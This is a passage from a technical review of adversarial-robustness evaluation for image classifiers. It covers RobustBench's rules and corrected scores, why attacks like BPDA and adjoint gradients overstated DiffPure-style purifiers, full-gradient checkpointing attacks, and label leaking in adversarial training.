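- Its gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general. Attacking a model with zero gradients requires either gradient-free methods, which are weaker, or an attack tailored to that model.
- It must give the same output every time it processes the same input. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and averaging them with EOT does not always solve the problem. The definition of robust accuracy also changes when the answer varies from run to run.
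- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

RobustBench excludes defences that break these rules because they often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on all of them. The restriction is meant to keep scores accurate for a limited class of models, since admitting every defence would risk drastic overestimates. The project's documentation makes an exception for defences with a proof of robustness.

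To enter, a designer must have a public paper and share the trained model, though not necessarily publicly. The RobustBench team then runs AutoAttack itself. The results hardly depend on the random seed. Four runs on a WideResNet-28-10 gave 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Each run took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

With the designers' permission, the team also adds the trained models to a collection that anyone can download and load with a line or two of code. Attack developers can use it to test their attacks on dozens of networks. Before the collection existed, researchers had mostly tried new attacks on the same two well-known defences, where the best attacks differed by only a few hundredths of a point and some may have been overfitted to those models.

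### How outsiders correct a score

A fixed suite can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack would find, and designers may adapt their defences to it. RobustBench therefore publishes two figures for each entry, the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has reported, and ranks the models by the lower one. AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square Attack brings the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, because a gradient-free attack shouldn't normally do better than gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning after Xiao and colleagues' network scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and thirty restarts of Square Attack reduced this to 7.4%.

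The warning can't help if the gradient attacks and Square Attack fail on the same images. Outside evaluations have to catch such cases, and by April 2026 they had lowered several prominent scores. The table shows four entries that add a component to an adversarially trained model. MeanSparse, which is added after training, suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. The neural ODE block passes those values through a differential equation. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

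| Entry | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack alone, the components added between 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under stronger attacks, every modified model scored below the model it started from. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was APGD with BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-differentiate part of a defence with a simple approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE block, RobustBench lists a combination of AutoAttack and perturbations transferred from the original network. The CIFAR-100 corrections on RobustBench also include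 a much smaller one, in which the MALT attack lowered the leading model's score by 0.01 points.

So AutoAttack can overstate the robustness even of models that meet all three conditions, by enough to change which model ranks first. An overstated score can also stay in use after it has been corrected. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy the ranked models lose, still calls the larger MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

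### The standings in 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a paper from September 2026, still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool and RobustBench as the reference benchmark. On 2 April 2026, the leader for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes was a WideResNet-94-16 published in 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

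RobustBench has a column for extra training data, but it does not count synthetic images, so the leader is listed as using no extra data. This matters when choosing a fair baseline. Eight networks on the list share the plain WideResNet-70-16 design. The two trained without additional images score 57.14% and 57.61%. The other six range from 63.35%, with 1 million synthetic images, to 70.69%, with 50 million from a better generator. The training methods differ too, but the overall range of 13.6 points is larger than most of the gaps that purification papers report between the two kinds of defence.

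Scores on ImageNet are lower even though the limit is only half as large. The best AutoAttack score there was about 59.6% in June 2024, when MeanSparse raised the record by 0.08 points. That gain is doubtful given what happened to MeanSparse on the CIFAR leaderboards. Bunzel counts 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, with an average robust accuracy of 46.7%.

### Purifiers and borrowed baselines

DiffPure draws fresh noise for every input, so it fails the condition on randomness. A designer could fix the noise in advance, but gradients through a long chain of denoising steps would still take a lot of computation, which is also the reason for the condition on optimisation loops. Croce and colleagues give Defense-GAN, an early purifier built on a generative model, as one example of a defence with such a loop. The best-known purifiers are neither deterministic nor easy to differentiate, and a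 purifier would have to be both to qualify for RobustBench.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could bias the leaderboard and discourage some kinds of research, and they promise to relax them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded defences, so the exclusion doesn't mean that purification fails. They also mention a possible evaluation for defences that adapt at test time. The exclusion partly conflicts with the earlier AutoAttack paper, in which Croce and Hein call their method suitable for randomised defences too. But in later evaluations of purifiers, PGD with EOT found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did, which supports RobustBench's more cautious position.

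Because the leaderboard does not list purifiers, a paper on purification often takes its adversarially trained baselines from there and compares them with its own measurement of the purifier. Both scores may be labelled "AutoAttack" yet differ greatly in reliability. The RobustBench team measured the baseline on all 10,000 test images with exact gradients, and anyone who finds a stronger attack can have the score lowered. The purifier's own designers measured its score, perhaps on a few hundred images and with approximate gradients, and no public list tracks corrections to it.

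In Croce and Hein's re-tests, the median fall from the published score was 4.0 points for their 25 deterministic CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8/255, and 22.6 points for the nine results on randomised defences. Nine results from three papers are a small sample, and three of the results re-use the same models at a smaller limit. Still, DiffPure's published lead over the best trained network of the same design was only 5.4 points, so a fall near the median for randomised defences would wipe it out.

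The baseline can also go out of date. Nie and colleagues gave 65.24% as the best score for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra data, but the best one on RobustBench in April 2026 scored 67.73%. That would cut DiffPure's lead to 2.9 points, even with its original score of 70.64%.

The label "AutoAttack" doesn't guarantee the full test either. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper re-tests its baselines the same way, so its own comparisons are consistent, but comparing its scores with RobustBench's would give its models a small advantage.

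Papers With Code 2's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10* table ranks models by AutoAttack score without RobustBench's admission rules. A randomised network from 2021 is first with 82.6%, almost 9 points above RobustBench's leader. The figure might be right, but RobustBench's rules exclude the network because there is no standard way to check its score.

### What a high rank does and doesn't imply

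Croce and colleagues also tested the ranked models on images from outside the leaderboards' setting. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to classify more images correctly in other collections of similar photographs and in corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Some of this may reflect better classifiers, since the more robust models often had higher clean accuracy too. When the researchers attacked the models on these other images, using the same type and size of change as in training, models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 again tended to be more robust. A good rank therefore carries over fairly well to new images, as long as the attacker stays within Δ.

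Robustness from adversarial training carries over less dependably to new kinds of change. Adversarial training helps against common corruptions on average, and ℓ2-trained models benefit most. But in a demonstration by Croce and colleagues with 1,000 images under the heaviest fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three ℓ∞-trained networks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% right.

Models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard can also be weak against attacks under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten leading CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard in March 2026 and found a mean gap of 23.5 points when it considered the worst case over several norms. The fifth-ranked network on RobustBench, with 70.69%, appears to be the Wang and colleagues network that scored only 8.48% under ℓ1 changes in Huang and colleagues' table. Croce and colleagues say RobustBench could add leaderboards for combined norms and for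 changes unseen in training.

The ranking by robust accuracy also doesn't show how much accuracy robust models lose on clean images. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞ changes with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. RobustBench lists each robust model's clean accuracy, but readers have to find the ordinary model's figure elsewhere. If attacks are rare, the loss of clean accuracy may matter more to a user than several points of robust accuracy.

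Some critics object to the test itself. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned the benchmark when the best models scored around 60%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) sums up earlier criticism that AutoAttack alters images so much that a detector can easily spot the changes, and that its results depend on image resolution. The objection about detection matters if the system includes a detector, but then the detector is part of the defence, and a white-box attacker would try to evade it too. If the system has no detector, an easily detected change does as much harm as a subtle one.

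The ranking is still a valid measure of how well a model withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on small photographs. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, because these limits may not represent the threats a deployed system will face. When "73.7% robust" is quoted without its threat model, it sounds like a general property of the network, and a purifier that was never eligible for the list seems to have ranked below that network.

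## The case that purification scores rest on weak attacks

Some researchers think the larger error in the comparison is in the purifier's score. An adversarially trained model may do badly against changes it never trained on, but its score within the declared limits is usually accurate to within a few points. A purifier's published score can be tens of points too high within those limits because the attack was too weak.

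The argument is older than diffusion-based purification. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: adversarial examples still existed, but following the gradient no longer led to them. This can happen when a step has no useful derivative, when the gradient changes randomly between runs, or when a very deep computation makes it vanish or explode. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

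Designers of later defences did try adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences that had been tested this way. They concluded that adaptive attacks must be tuned to each defence and cannot be automated. In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested defences that do extra work at test time, a group that includes purifiers. None was significantly more robust than defences that change neither the model nor the input at test time, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect. That study came out shortly before DiffPure. Lee and Kim then examined diffusion-based purifiers, and their recommendations largely follow those of Croce, Gowal and colleagues.

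### Why a purifier is hard to attack

A white-box attacker knows DiffPure's classifier, its diffusion model and its noise level, but still needs an accurate gradient at a bearable cost. Write $u_0$ for the noisy image at the start of denoising and $u_k = D_k(u_{k-1}, z_k)$ for the image after step $k$, where $z_k$ is the fresh noise in that step. After $N$ steps, the classifier receives $u_N$. By the chain rule,

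$$\nabla_{u_0} L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_N^\top \, \nabla_{u_N} L$$

The matrix $J_k$ describes how each output value of step $k$ changes with each input value. The noise-adding stage before denoising only multiplies the gradient by a constant, which does not affect PGD under the ℓ∞ limit because PGD uses only the gradient's signs.

Software normally computes such a product by storing every network layer's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass uses them. DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and each step runs a large network. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps into 40 GB of graphics memory.

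Attackers face other obstacles besides memory. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that such a chain has thousands of layers, so the gradient may vanish or explode during backpropagation. The gradient also changes from run to run because the noise does.

These obstacles make adversarial examples harder to find, but not necessarily rarer. Li and colleagues tested this with a version of DiffPure whose denoising steps are deterministic. Under a strong attack, it scored 41.21% with 100 denoising steps, 42.16% with five and 41.41% with one. The extra steps made the attack require far more computation but didn't measurably improve robustness.

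### BPDA: leaving the purifier out of the gradient

For years, attackers usually avoided the memory problem by applying BPDA to the whole purifier. BPDA replaces the purifier with a simple approximation when computing the gradient, often the identity function, on the reasoning that a purifier's output looks much like its input. In that case, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it directly to the unpurified one, as if every $J_k$ were the identity matrix.

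BPDA can fail when, for example, a purifier only replaces two neighbouring pixel values with their average. Suppose that, at the purified image, the classifier's loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the first value and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. With BPDA, the attacker raises the first value and lowers the second by the same amount. This leaves the average unchanged, so the purified image doesn't change either. Raising either input by one unit raises both purified values by half a unit. That adds 1.5 to the loss through the first value and subtracts 0.5 through the second, so the attacker should have raised both inputs.

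BPDA is suited to components that have no usable derivative. Diffusion-based purifiers usually have one, but BPDA does not use it. Lee and Kim compared BPDA with attacks that differentiate through the defence, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a relative of DiffPure that steers the denoising back towards the input image, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under the attacks that use the derivative. ADP, an earlier purifier that takes at most eight steps, fell from 66.91% to 33.48%. DISCO, which predicts clean colours pixel by pixel without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

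Weak attacks can also mislead the people who design purifiers. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without its steering and with two versions of it:

| Steering in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD through an approximate purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| By squared pixel difference | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| By structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA, so a designer would choose the one with the highest clean accuracy, which is by far the easiest to break.

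### Averaging over the noise

EOT deals with the randomness. The attacker wants a change that works on average over the purifier's noise, so each step follows the average gradient over $K$ runs:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(f(T(x,z)),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x,z_k)),y\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for all the random numbers in one run. The evaluations of DiffPure discussed here mostly use $K = 20$, which reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5. Doubling $K$ doubles the computation and reduces the error by only about another 30%. Li and colleagues found that going from 20 runs to 40 changed DiffPure's score only from 45.83% to 45.64%.

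EOT can't fix a gradient that is wrong for reasons other than randomness. Averaging twenty BPDA gradients, for example, still ignores how the purifier responds to changes in its input. Most of the weak evaluations of DiffPure used EOT, so ignoring randomness doesn't explain their high scores.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method in DiffPure's main tests because they recognised that BPDA was inadequate. The method treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. A second equation, solved backwards, recovers the images along the path together with the gradient, so memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes.

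In theory this gives the full gradient, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, so the path it recovers in the backward pass can differ from the one the image took in the forward pass. Nie and colleagues say that the computed gradient closely matches the true one if the solver's numerical error is small.

Lee and Kim checked this on a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten denoising steps, few enough to backpropagate through directly. Accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. The defence and the attack algorithm were the same, so the 34.5-point difference comes from the gradients. Ten coarse steps are a hard case for a numerical solver, though, and the adjoint method doesn't always fail this badly. Nie and colleagues had themselves used adjoint gradients to reduce a deterministic version's accuracy to 39.86%.

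The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. SODEF is a defence that passes a classifier's internal values through a differential equation, and its designers also tested it with the adjoint method. In Lee and Kim's re-test under AutoAttack, the classifier alone scored 53.69%. Adding SODEF seemed to raise the score to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but the score fell to 49.28% under direct backpropagation, which means SODEF had lowered robustness by at least four points.

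### A surrogate with fewer steps

Lee and Kim's own remedy relies on the fact that diffusion models can remove the same total noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker backpropagates through a surrogate, a version of the purifier with fewer steps, and then feeds the resulting adversarial examples to the full purifier. For DiffPure, the surrogate took 20 steps instead of 100, and PGD with EOT lowered accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used adjoint gradients.

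The surrogate's gradient is exact, but it is the gradient of a slightly different defence. How much this matters depends on how coarse the surrogate is. DiffPure's accuracy was 50.12% with a ten-step surrogate and 62.93% with a four-step one, so an evaluator limited to four steps by a smaller graphics card would have reported a more robust purifier.

This weakness affects Lee and Kim's own purifier more than DiffPure. Their purifier cleans each CIFAR-10 image in eight rounds, with 470 denoising steps in total, and combines ten such runs. They tried six surrogates for the attack and reported the lowest accuracy, 55.82%, which came from a surrogate with seven steps. One with 20 steps gave a slightly weaker attack, so more steps don't always help. But seven steps approximate 470 only crudely, and the true robustness could be well below 55.82%.

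### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real purifier. During the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image and the noise at each step and discards the network's intermediate activations. During the backward pass, the attacker takes the last saved image, repeats that one step with the same noise, computes the gradient through it and frees the memory. The attacker then does the same for each earlier step, back to the start of the chain.

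At any moment, memory holds the intermediate values of only one denoising step. The number of saved images grows with the number of steps, but a hundred CIFAR-10 images take up just over a megabyte, and the saved noise takes about as much again. The computation takes longer because every denoising step runs twice.

Checkpointing dates from 2016, and several groups have applied it to purifiers. Chen and colleagues used it on DiffPure in 2023 and reported 53.52%, but Li and colleagues say Chen's attack used too few steps or too few EOT runs. Li and colleagues combined checkpointing with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT runs per step. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) built a similar attack and checked that its gradients matched ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million.

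The computation required helps to explain why people used weaker attacks. Attacking one image with Li and colleagues' settings takes 400,000 runs of the diffusion network (100 denoising steps × 20 EOT runs × 200 attack steps). On Du and colleagues' hardware, a full-gradient attack took 18 minutes per image, compared with about 4 minutes for the surrogate attack. The adjoint method, which approximates the gradient, took 23 minutes, so in that set-up it was slower than the exact calculation.

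Even an exact gradient can be useless if the defence has the wrong shape. Du and colleagues ran into this with a 2021 purifier based on an energy function $U$, a network whose output is low for images that resemble its training data. Each of its 1,500 steps moves the image downhill and adds noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \eta z_k, \qquad J_k = I - \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_k)$$

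The original network is piecewise linear, so the second derivative $\nabla^2 U$ is zero almost everywhere and $J_k$ is the identity. The full gradient is then the same as the BPDA gradient, and checkpointing has no benefit. Du and colleagues therefore trained a smooth version of the network, which scored 44.14% under BPDA and 8.43% under the full-gradient attack. Strictly, this drop applies only to the smooth version, though an attacker could compute perturbations on that version and try them on the original.

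Kang and colleagues' DiffAttack also recomputes the purifier in segments to save memory, but it adds a second loss that pushes the images in the denoising process away from those in the noise-adding process. This loss is meant to give the attack a useful signal at intermediate steps in case the classifier's gradient vanishes. They report that on CIFAR-10, DiffAttack lowers accuracy by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks.

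Du and colleagues dispute this. They read DiffAttack's code as still relying on the adjoint method against DiffPure, and as approximating the gradient for other purifiers too. When they ran DiffAttack and scored its final images again, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49%, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had published. An attack using the full gradient of the ordinary classification loss lowered it to 45.69% on the same set of images. This attack used no special loss and still did better than DiffAttack, so vanishing gradients don't seem to be the main obstacle to attacking DiffPure.

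### How DiffPure's score fell

The table gives DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The two right-hand columns show different classifiers behind the same purifier, and all the attacks average over random runs.

| Gradient | Attack | Tested by | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | BPDA | Lee and Kim | 81.45 | |
| Adjoint | AutoAttack | Nie and colleagues | 70.64 | 71.29 |
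| Surrogate, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Lee and Kim | 63.60 | 66.06 |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | PGD | Lee and Kim | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| Full, checkpointed | APGD | Du and colleagues | 45.69 | |
| Full, checkpointed | PGD | Du and colleagues | 43.53 | |
| Full, checkpointed | PGD | Li and colleagues | | 45.83 |

Li and colleagues don't name the classifier behind their 45.83% figure, but they compare the figure with two earlier results for WideResNet-70-16 and use that network in their main CIFAR-10 tests. Du and colleagues' figures come from purifying each attacked image once. When they averaged over 50 purifications, the scores were 42.75% under APGD and 41.76% under PGD.

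Each evaluation used slightly more than 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. The differences between the last three rows are too small to distinguish from noise. The same is true of the change from the surrogate to the full gradient for the smaller classifier, but the fall of 5.3 points for the larger one is probably real. Du and colleagues re-ran the surrogate attack on their own images and got 50.39%, almost seven points above their full-gradient result. But clean accuracy was only 80.00% in that run, compared with 88.82% in the full-gradient run. Clean accuracy shouldn't depend on the attack, so the two runs probably didn't test quite the same defence.

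Two teams with separate implementations of the full gradient thus get about 45%. Li and colleagues also doubled the number of attack steps to 400, and the score didn't fall. The score is still an upper bound, but there's no sign that more of the same computation would lower it much.

These results also help explain why DiffPure lost 31 points of robust accuracy when Nie and colleagues made its denoising steps deterministic. Under Li and colleagues' full-gradient attack, the random version scored 45.83% and the deterministic one 41.21%, a gap of less than 5 points. Lee and Kim found an 11-point gap between similar versions. Randomness may help a little, but most of its apparent benefit came from disrupting a weak attack.

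DiffPure scores in the mid-forties under full-gradient attack, while an unprotected classifier scores zero. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores about the same under AutoAttack, 44.0%, with slightly lower clean accuracy. DiffPure therefore does provide protection, but only about as much as the earliest successful adversarial training, and no more than the best adversarial training.

Li and colleagues applied their attack to several purifiers in front of WideResNet-70-16. DiffPure, run with five deterministic steps, scored 42.2%. A 2023 variant with extra random steps scored 43.75%, a difference well within sampling error. GDMP scored 22.07%, and a 2024 method that adjusts the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model scored 13.28%.

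### The same defences under two attacks

Lee and Kim's most useful table for comparing the two families reports results for each under both AutoAttack and PGD. These are its results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, again under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues published the adversarially trained network in 2021, having trained it without extra real photographs.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD |
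|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51 | 63.38 | 66.01 |
| ADP | 85.66 | 59.53 | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 63.60 | 46.84 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16 | 70.47 | 55.82 |

Under AutoAttack, DiffPure ties with the adversarially trained network, and Lee and Kim's purifier beats the network by seven points. Under PGD, the trained network leads DiffPure by 19 points and Lee and Kim's purifier by 10. Neither comparison is fair by itself, because AutoAttack is weak against the purifiers, and the PGD test used 200 steps with 20 runs each against the purifiers but only 20 steps against the trained network.

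Every score is an upper bound on robustness, so it makes sense to compare the defences by their lowest scores. These are 63.38% for the trained network, 46.84% for DiffPure and 55.82% for Lee and Kim's purifier. Adversarial training still has the highest score, though by smaller margins than in the PGD column. Testing every defence with AutoAttack would have hidden this result, even though it seems even-handed.

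It isn't clear why AutoAttack does so badly here. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is APGD's automatic step size, which random noise can disrupt. Their test seems to support this. Using full gradients against DiffPure with five deterministic denoising steps, AutoAttack left 62.70% accuracy and PGD left 42.2%. But Du and colleagues also used APGD with full gradients, and their result was within about two points of PGD's. Something in the implementation or in how the attack selects its final image may matter more than the step size.

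Lee and Kim's own figures under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 don't really support their conclusion that purifiers perform worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With WideResNet-28-10, the best adversarially trained model scored 85.05% under PGD but only 78.80% under AutoAttack. DiffPure's lowest score was roughly level with that, at 79.45%, and their own purifier's was higher, at 83.59%. However, the purifier scores again come from attacks that use surrogate gradients, and Du and colleagues' later full-gradient attack lowered DiffPure's ℓ2 result to 70.00% for a single purification.

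On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's purifier came out ahead even under ℓ∞. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a limit of 4/255, it scored 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best of three trained models and 38.71% for DiffPure. This is the paper's best evidence for purification, but the attack was much weaker than on CIFAR-10. PGD ran for 20 steps instead of 200, and the attack again used a short surrogate for the purifier's 620 denoising steps. Du and colleagues later attacked DiffPure with full gradients on ImageNet, also with a ResNet-50, and it scored 24%. They used only 100 images, so the standard error is about four points, but 24% is still far below 38.71%. Lee and Kim's purifier may well lose its narrow lead under the same attack.

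### Combining the two defences

If purification and adversarial training work in different ways, using both seems natural. Nie and colleagues reported that an adversarially trained classifier was more robust with DiffPure in front of it than alone, and Zhang and colleagues later reported a similar gain for COUP.

Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with a diffusion-based purifier that took five denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. They tested two adversarially trained classifiers at two noise levels. Level 100 corresponds to DiffPure's usual setting on CIFAR-10. The figures are robust accuracies under PGD.

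| Trained classifier | No purifier | Noise level 100 | Noise level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32 | 54.02 | 51.52 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03 | 58.24 | 52.97 |

Adding the purifier lowered robustness in all four cases. For TRADES at the lower noise level, the loss is too small to mean much, but the classifier from Gowal and colleagues lost almost 11 points, and more noise lowered robustness further. PGD probably overestimates this classifier's robustness slightly, since Lee and Kim's AutoAttack score for what appears to be the same network is 66.10%. Measured from that score, the loss is still about 8 points, and a stronger attack on the combined system could only increase it.

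A likely reason is that the purifier changes the image more than the classifier was trained to handle. The classifier learned to handle changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, but the purifier adds much more noise than that before reconstructing the picture, and the result can differ from the original by far more than 8 levels. An attacker can influence where the reconstruction goes wrong by choosing the input carefully. The purifier still greatly improves an ordinary classifier, which had no robustness to lose.

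This makes Zhang and colleagues' gain for COUP hard to accept without a closer test. COUP skips the noise-adding step, so Lee and Kim's result doesn't automatically apply to it, but an attack that can't reliably differentiate through the purifier would produce the same apparent gain.

### How purifier designers have responded

Li and colleagues build purifiers themselves, and they accept most of the criticism. They say earlier evaluations of DiffPure gave a false sense of security, and they advise designers against adding denoising steps just to complicate the attack. A purifier with five deterministic steps is about as robust as one with a hundred. A full-gradient attack on the five-step purifier takes about as much compute as AutoAttack, so anyone publishing one can test it properly.

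They then use the strong attack to test their own purifier, ADBM, which starts from the same kind of diffusion model as DiffPure and trains it further to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones. Under full-gradient PGD, ADBM scored 47.7% and DiffPure 42.2%, with about the same clean accuracy. The gain is modest but less likely than the older claims to be a product of a weak attack. Li and colleagues call ADBM competitive with adversarial training on ℓ∞ changes, although the best adversarially trained model in their table scores 70.72%. On unseen types of change, they report much better results for ADBM.

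They also argue that white-box attacks are unrealistic because a real attacker usually can't see the purifier and can only query the system or transfer perturbations from another model. Under four such attacks on CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ limit, DiffPure kept between 90.16% and 90.92% accuracy. The strongest adversarially trained model in the comparison fell to 76.30% under Square Attack, though it kept 90.34% under the transfer attack.

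Those figures may be more relevant than the white-box ones to someone who runs a service behind a query limit. But they don't show that adversarial examples are rare, because gradient attacks on the same purifier fool it on about half the images. Lee and Kim's purifier shows the same gap, scoring 89.38% under Square Attack and 55.82% under PGD. Square Attack searches by comparing outputs from one query to the next, which is difficult when the outputs vary at random, so it is a poor test of these defences.

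The transfer attack was also rather easy to resist, because Li and colleagues computed the changes on the classifier without a purifier. An attacker who suspects a purifier could put a publicly available diffusion model in front of a substitute classifier and attack the pair. The pair needn't match the real system exactly. When Lee and Kim used gradients from a deterministic version of a purifier to attack a version with random denoising steps, accuracy was 46.68%, compared with 44.77% when the two versions matched. Both versions used the same diffusion model and classifier, so a real attacker would do somewhat worse, but keeping the details of the denoising secret gives little protection.

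### Which purifiers have faced the full gradient

The published full-gradient tests cover mainly older designs. Du and colleagues' 2026 study attacked the energy-based purifier from 2021 and two diffusion-based purifiers from 2022, DiffPure and one that denoises in discrete steps. The latter scored 70.98% under BPDA and 41.56% under full-gradient PGD. Li and colleagues tested designs from 2021 to 2024, the newest of which, ADBM, is their own.

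None of these studies tested a purifier first published in 2025 or 2026. Some newer designs may have passed a full-gradient attack in their own papers, so it matters how the designers computed the gradient. A new purifier that scores 75% under BPDA, or under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, has been tested about as thoroughly as DiffPure had been in 2022.

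## What counts as having seen an attack

Purifier designers complain that adversarially trained models have "seen" the attack used to test them. RobustBench's designers reply that preparing for a declared attacker is legitimate. They can argue without settling anything because "seen" can refer to four different things.

| What the test repeats | Example of a test that does not repeat it |
|---|---|
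| The algorithm | Train on FGSM examples, test with PGD |
| The size of the change | Train with ε = 8/255, test with ε = 16/255 |
| The norm | Train under the ℓ∞ limit, test under the ℓ2 limit |
| The type of change | Train on altered pixel values, test with spatial distortion |

The size, norm and type define the set Δ of allowed changes, and the algorithm only searches that set. So if a better algorithm gives a lower score for the same set, that score replaces the higher one. Different scores for two different sets can both be correct.

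When purifier designers call an attack unseen, they mostly mean that its norm or type is new. Nie and colleagues count a threat as unseen only if its norm or type differs from the one in training. Lin and colleagues support their complaint about overfitting by comparing norms and types, although the complaint itself sounds like one about the attack algorithm. RobustBench deliberately tests with the same size, norm and type as in training, and relies on AutoAttack to vary the algorithm. Critics of purification, such as Lee and Kim, are also concerned with the algorithm.

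Every change allowed at ε = 4/255 is also allowed at ε = 8/255, and making no change is always allowed. True robust accuracy therefore can't rise as ε grows or exceed clean accuracy. Some measured scores do both, which is a sign of a bad search for adversarial examples.

### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet with FGSM examples in half of each batch. The network then classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, while under FGSM it was 86.2% at a limit of 2 levels per pixel value, 87.6% at 4, 88.7% at 8 and 87.0% at 16.

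FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the input, and it makes that change in one simple, predictable step, so the change can reveal the label. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking.

If a two-class classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, FGSM raises the loss by subtracting $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ from every picture in the positive class and adding it to every picture in the negative class, whatever the pictures show. A more flexible network trained on these pictures can learn to tell the classes apart by these two patterns alone, without using the original content. In real networks the gradient varies from picture to picture, but a single step still leaves a pattern regular enough for the network to use.

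Label leaking can go unnoticed when it is rare. Kurakin and colleagues went back to a 2014 network for handwritten digits and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images. The attack caused more errors than that, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy, which hid the leaking.

Their remedy was to leave the true label out of the attack. They took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely, and accuracy under attack fell back below clean accuracy. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that this removes the cause. It reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true label, and argues that leaking is a natural result of training on one-step examples. After such training, a small step in the direction that should raise the loss can lower it instead.

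Kurakin and colleagues' own results show that hiding the label doesn't make the robustness real. The table compares an ordinary network with one they trained on single steps towards the least likely class. It gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent, with ε in levels.

| Attack | Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
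| | Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| | Adversarially trained | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Several steps away from the true class | Ordinary | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| | Adversarially trained | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

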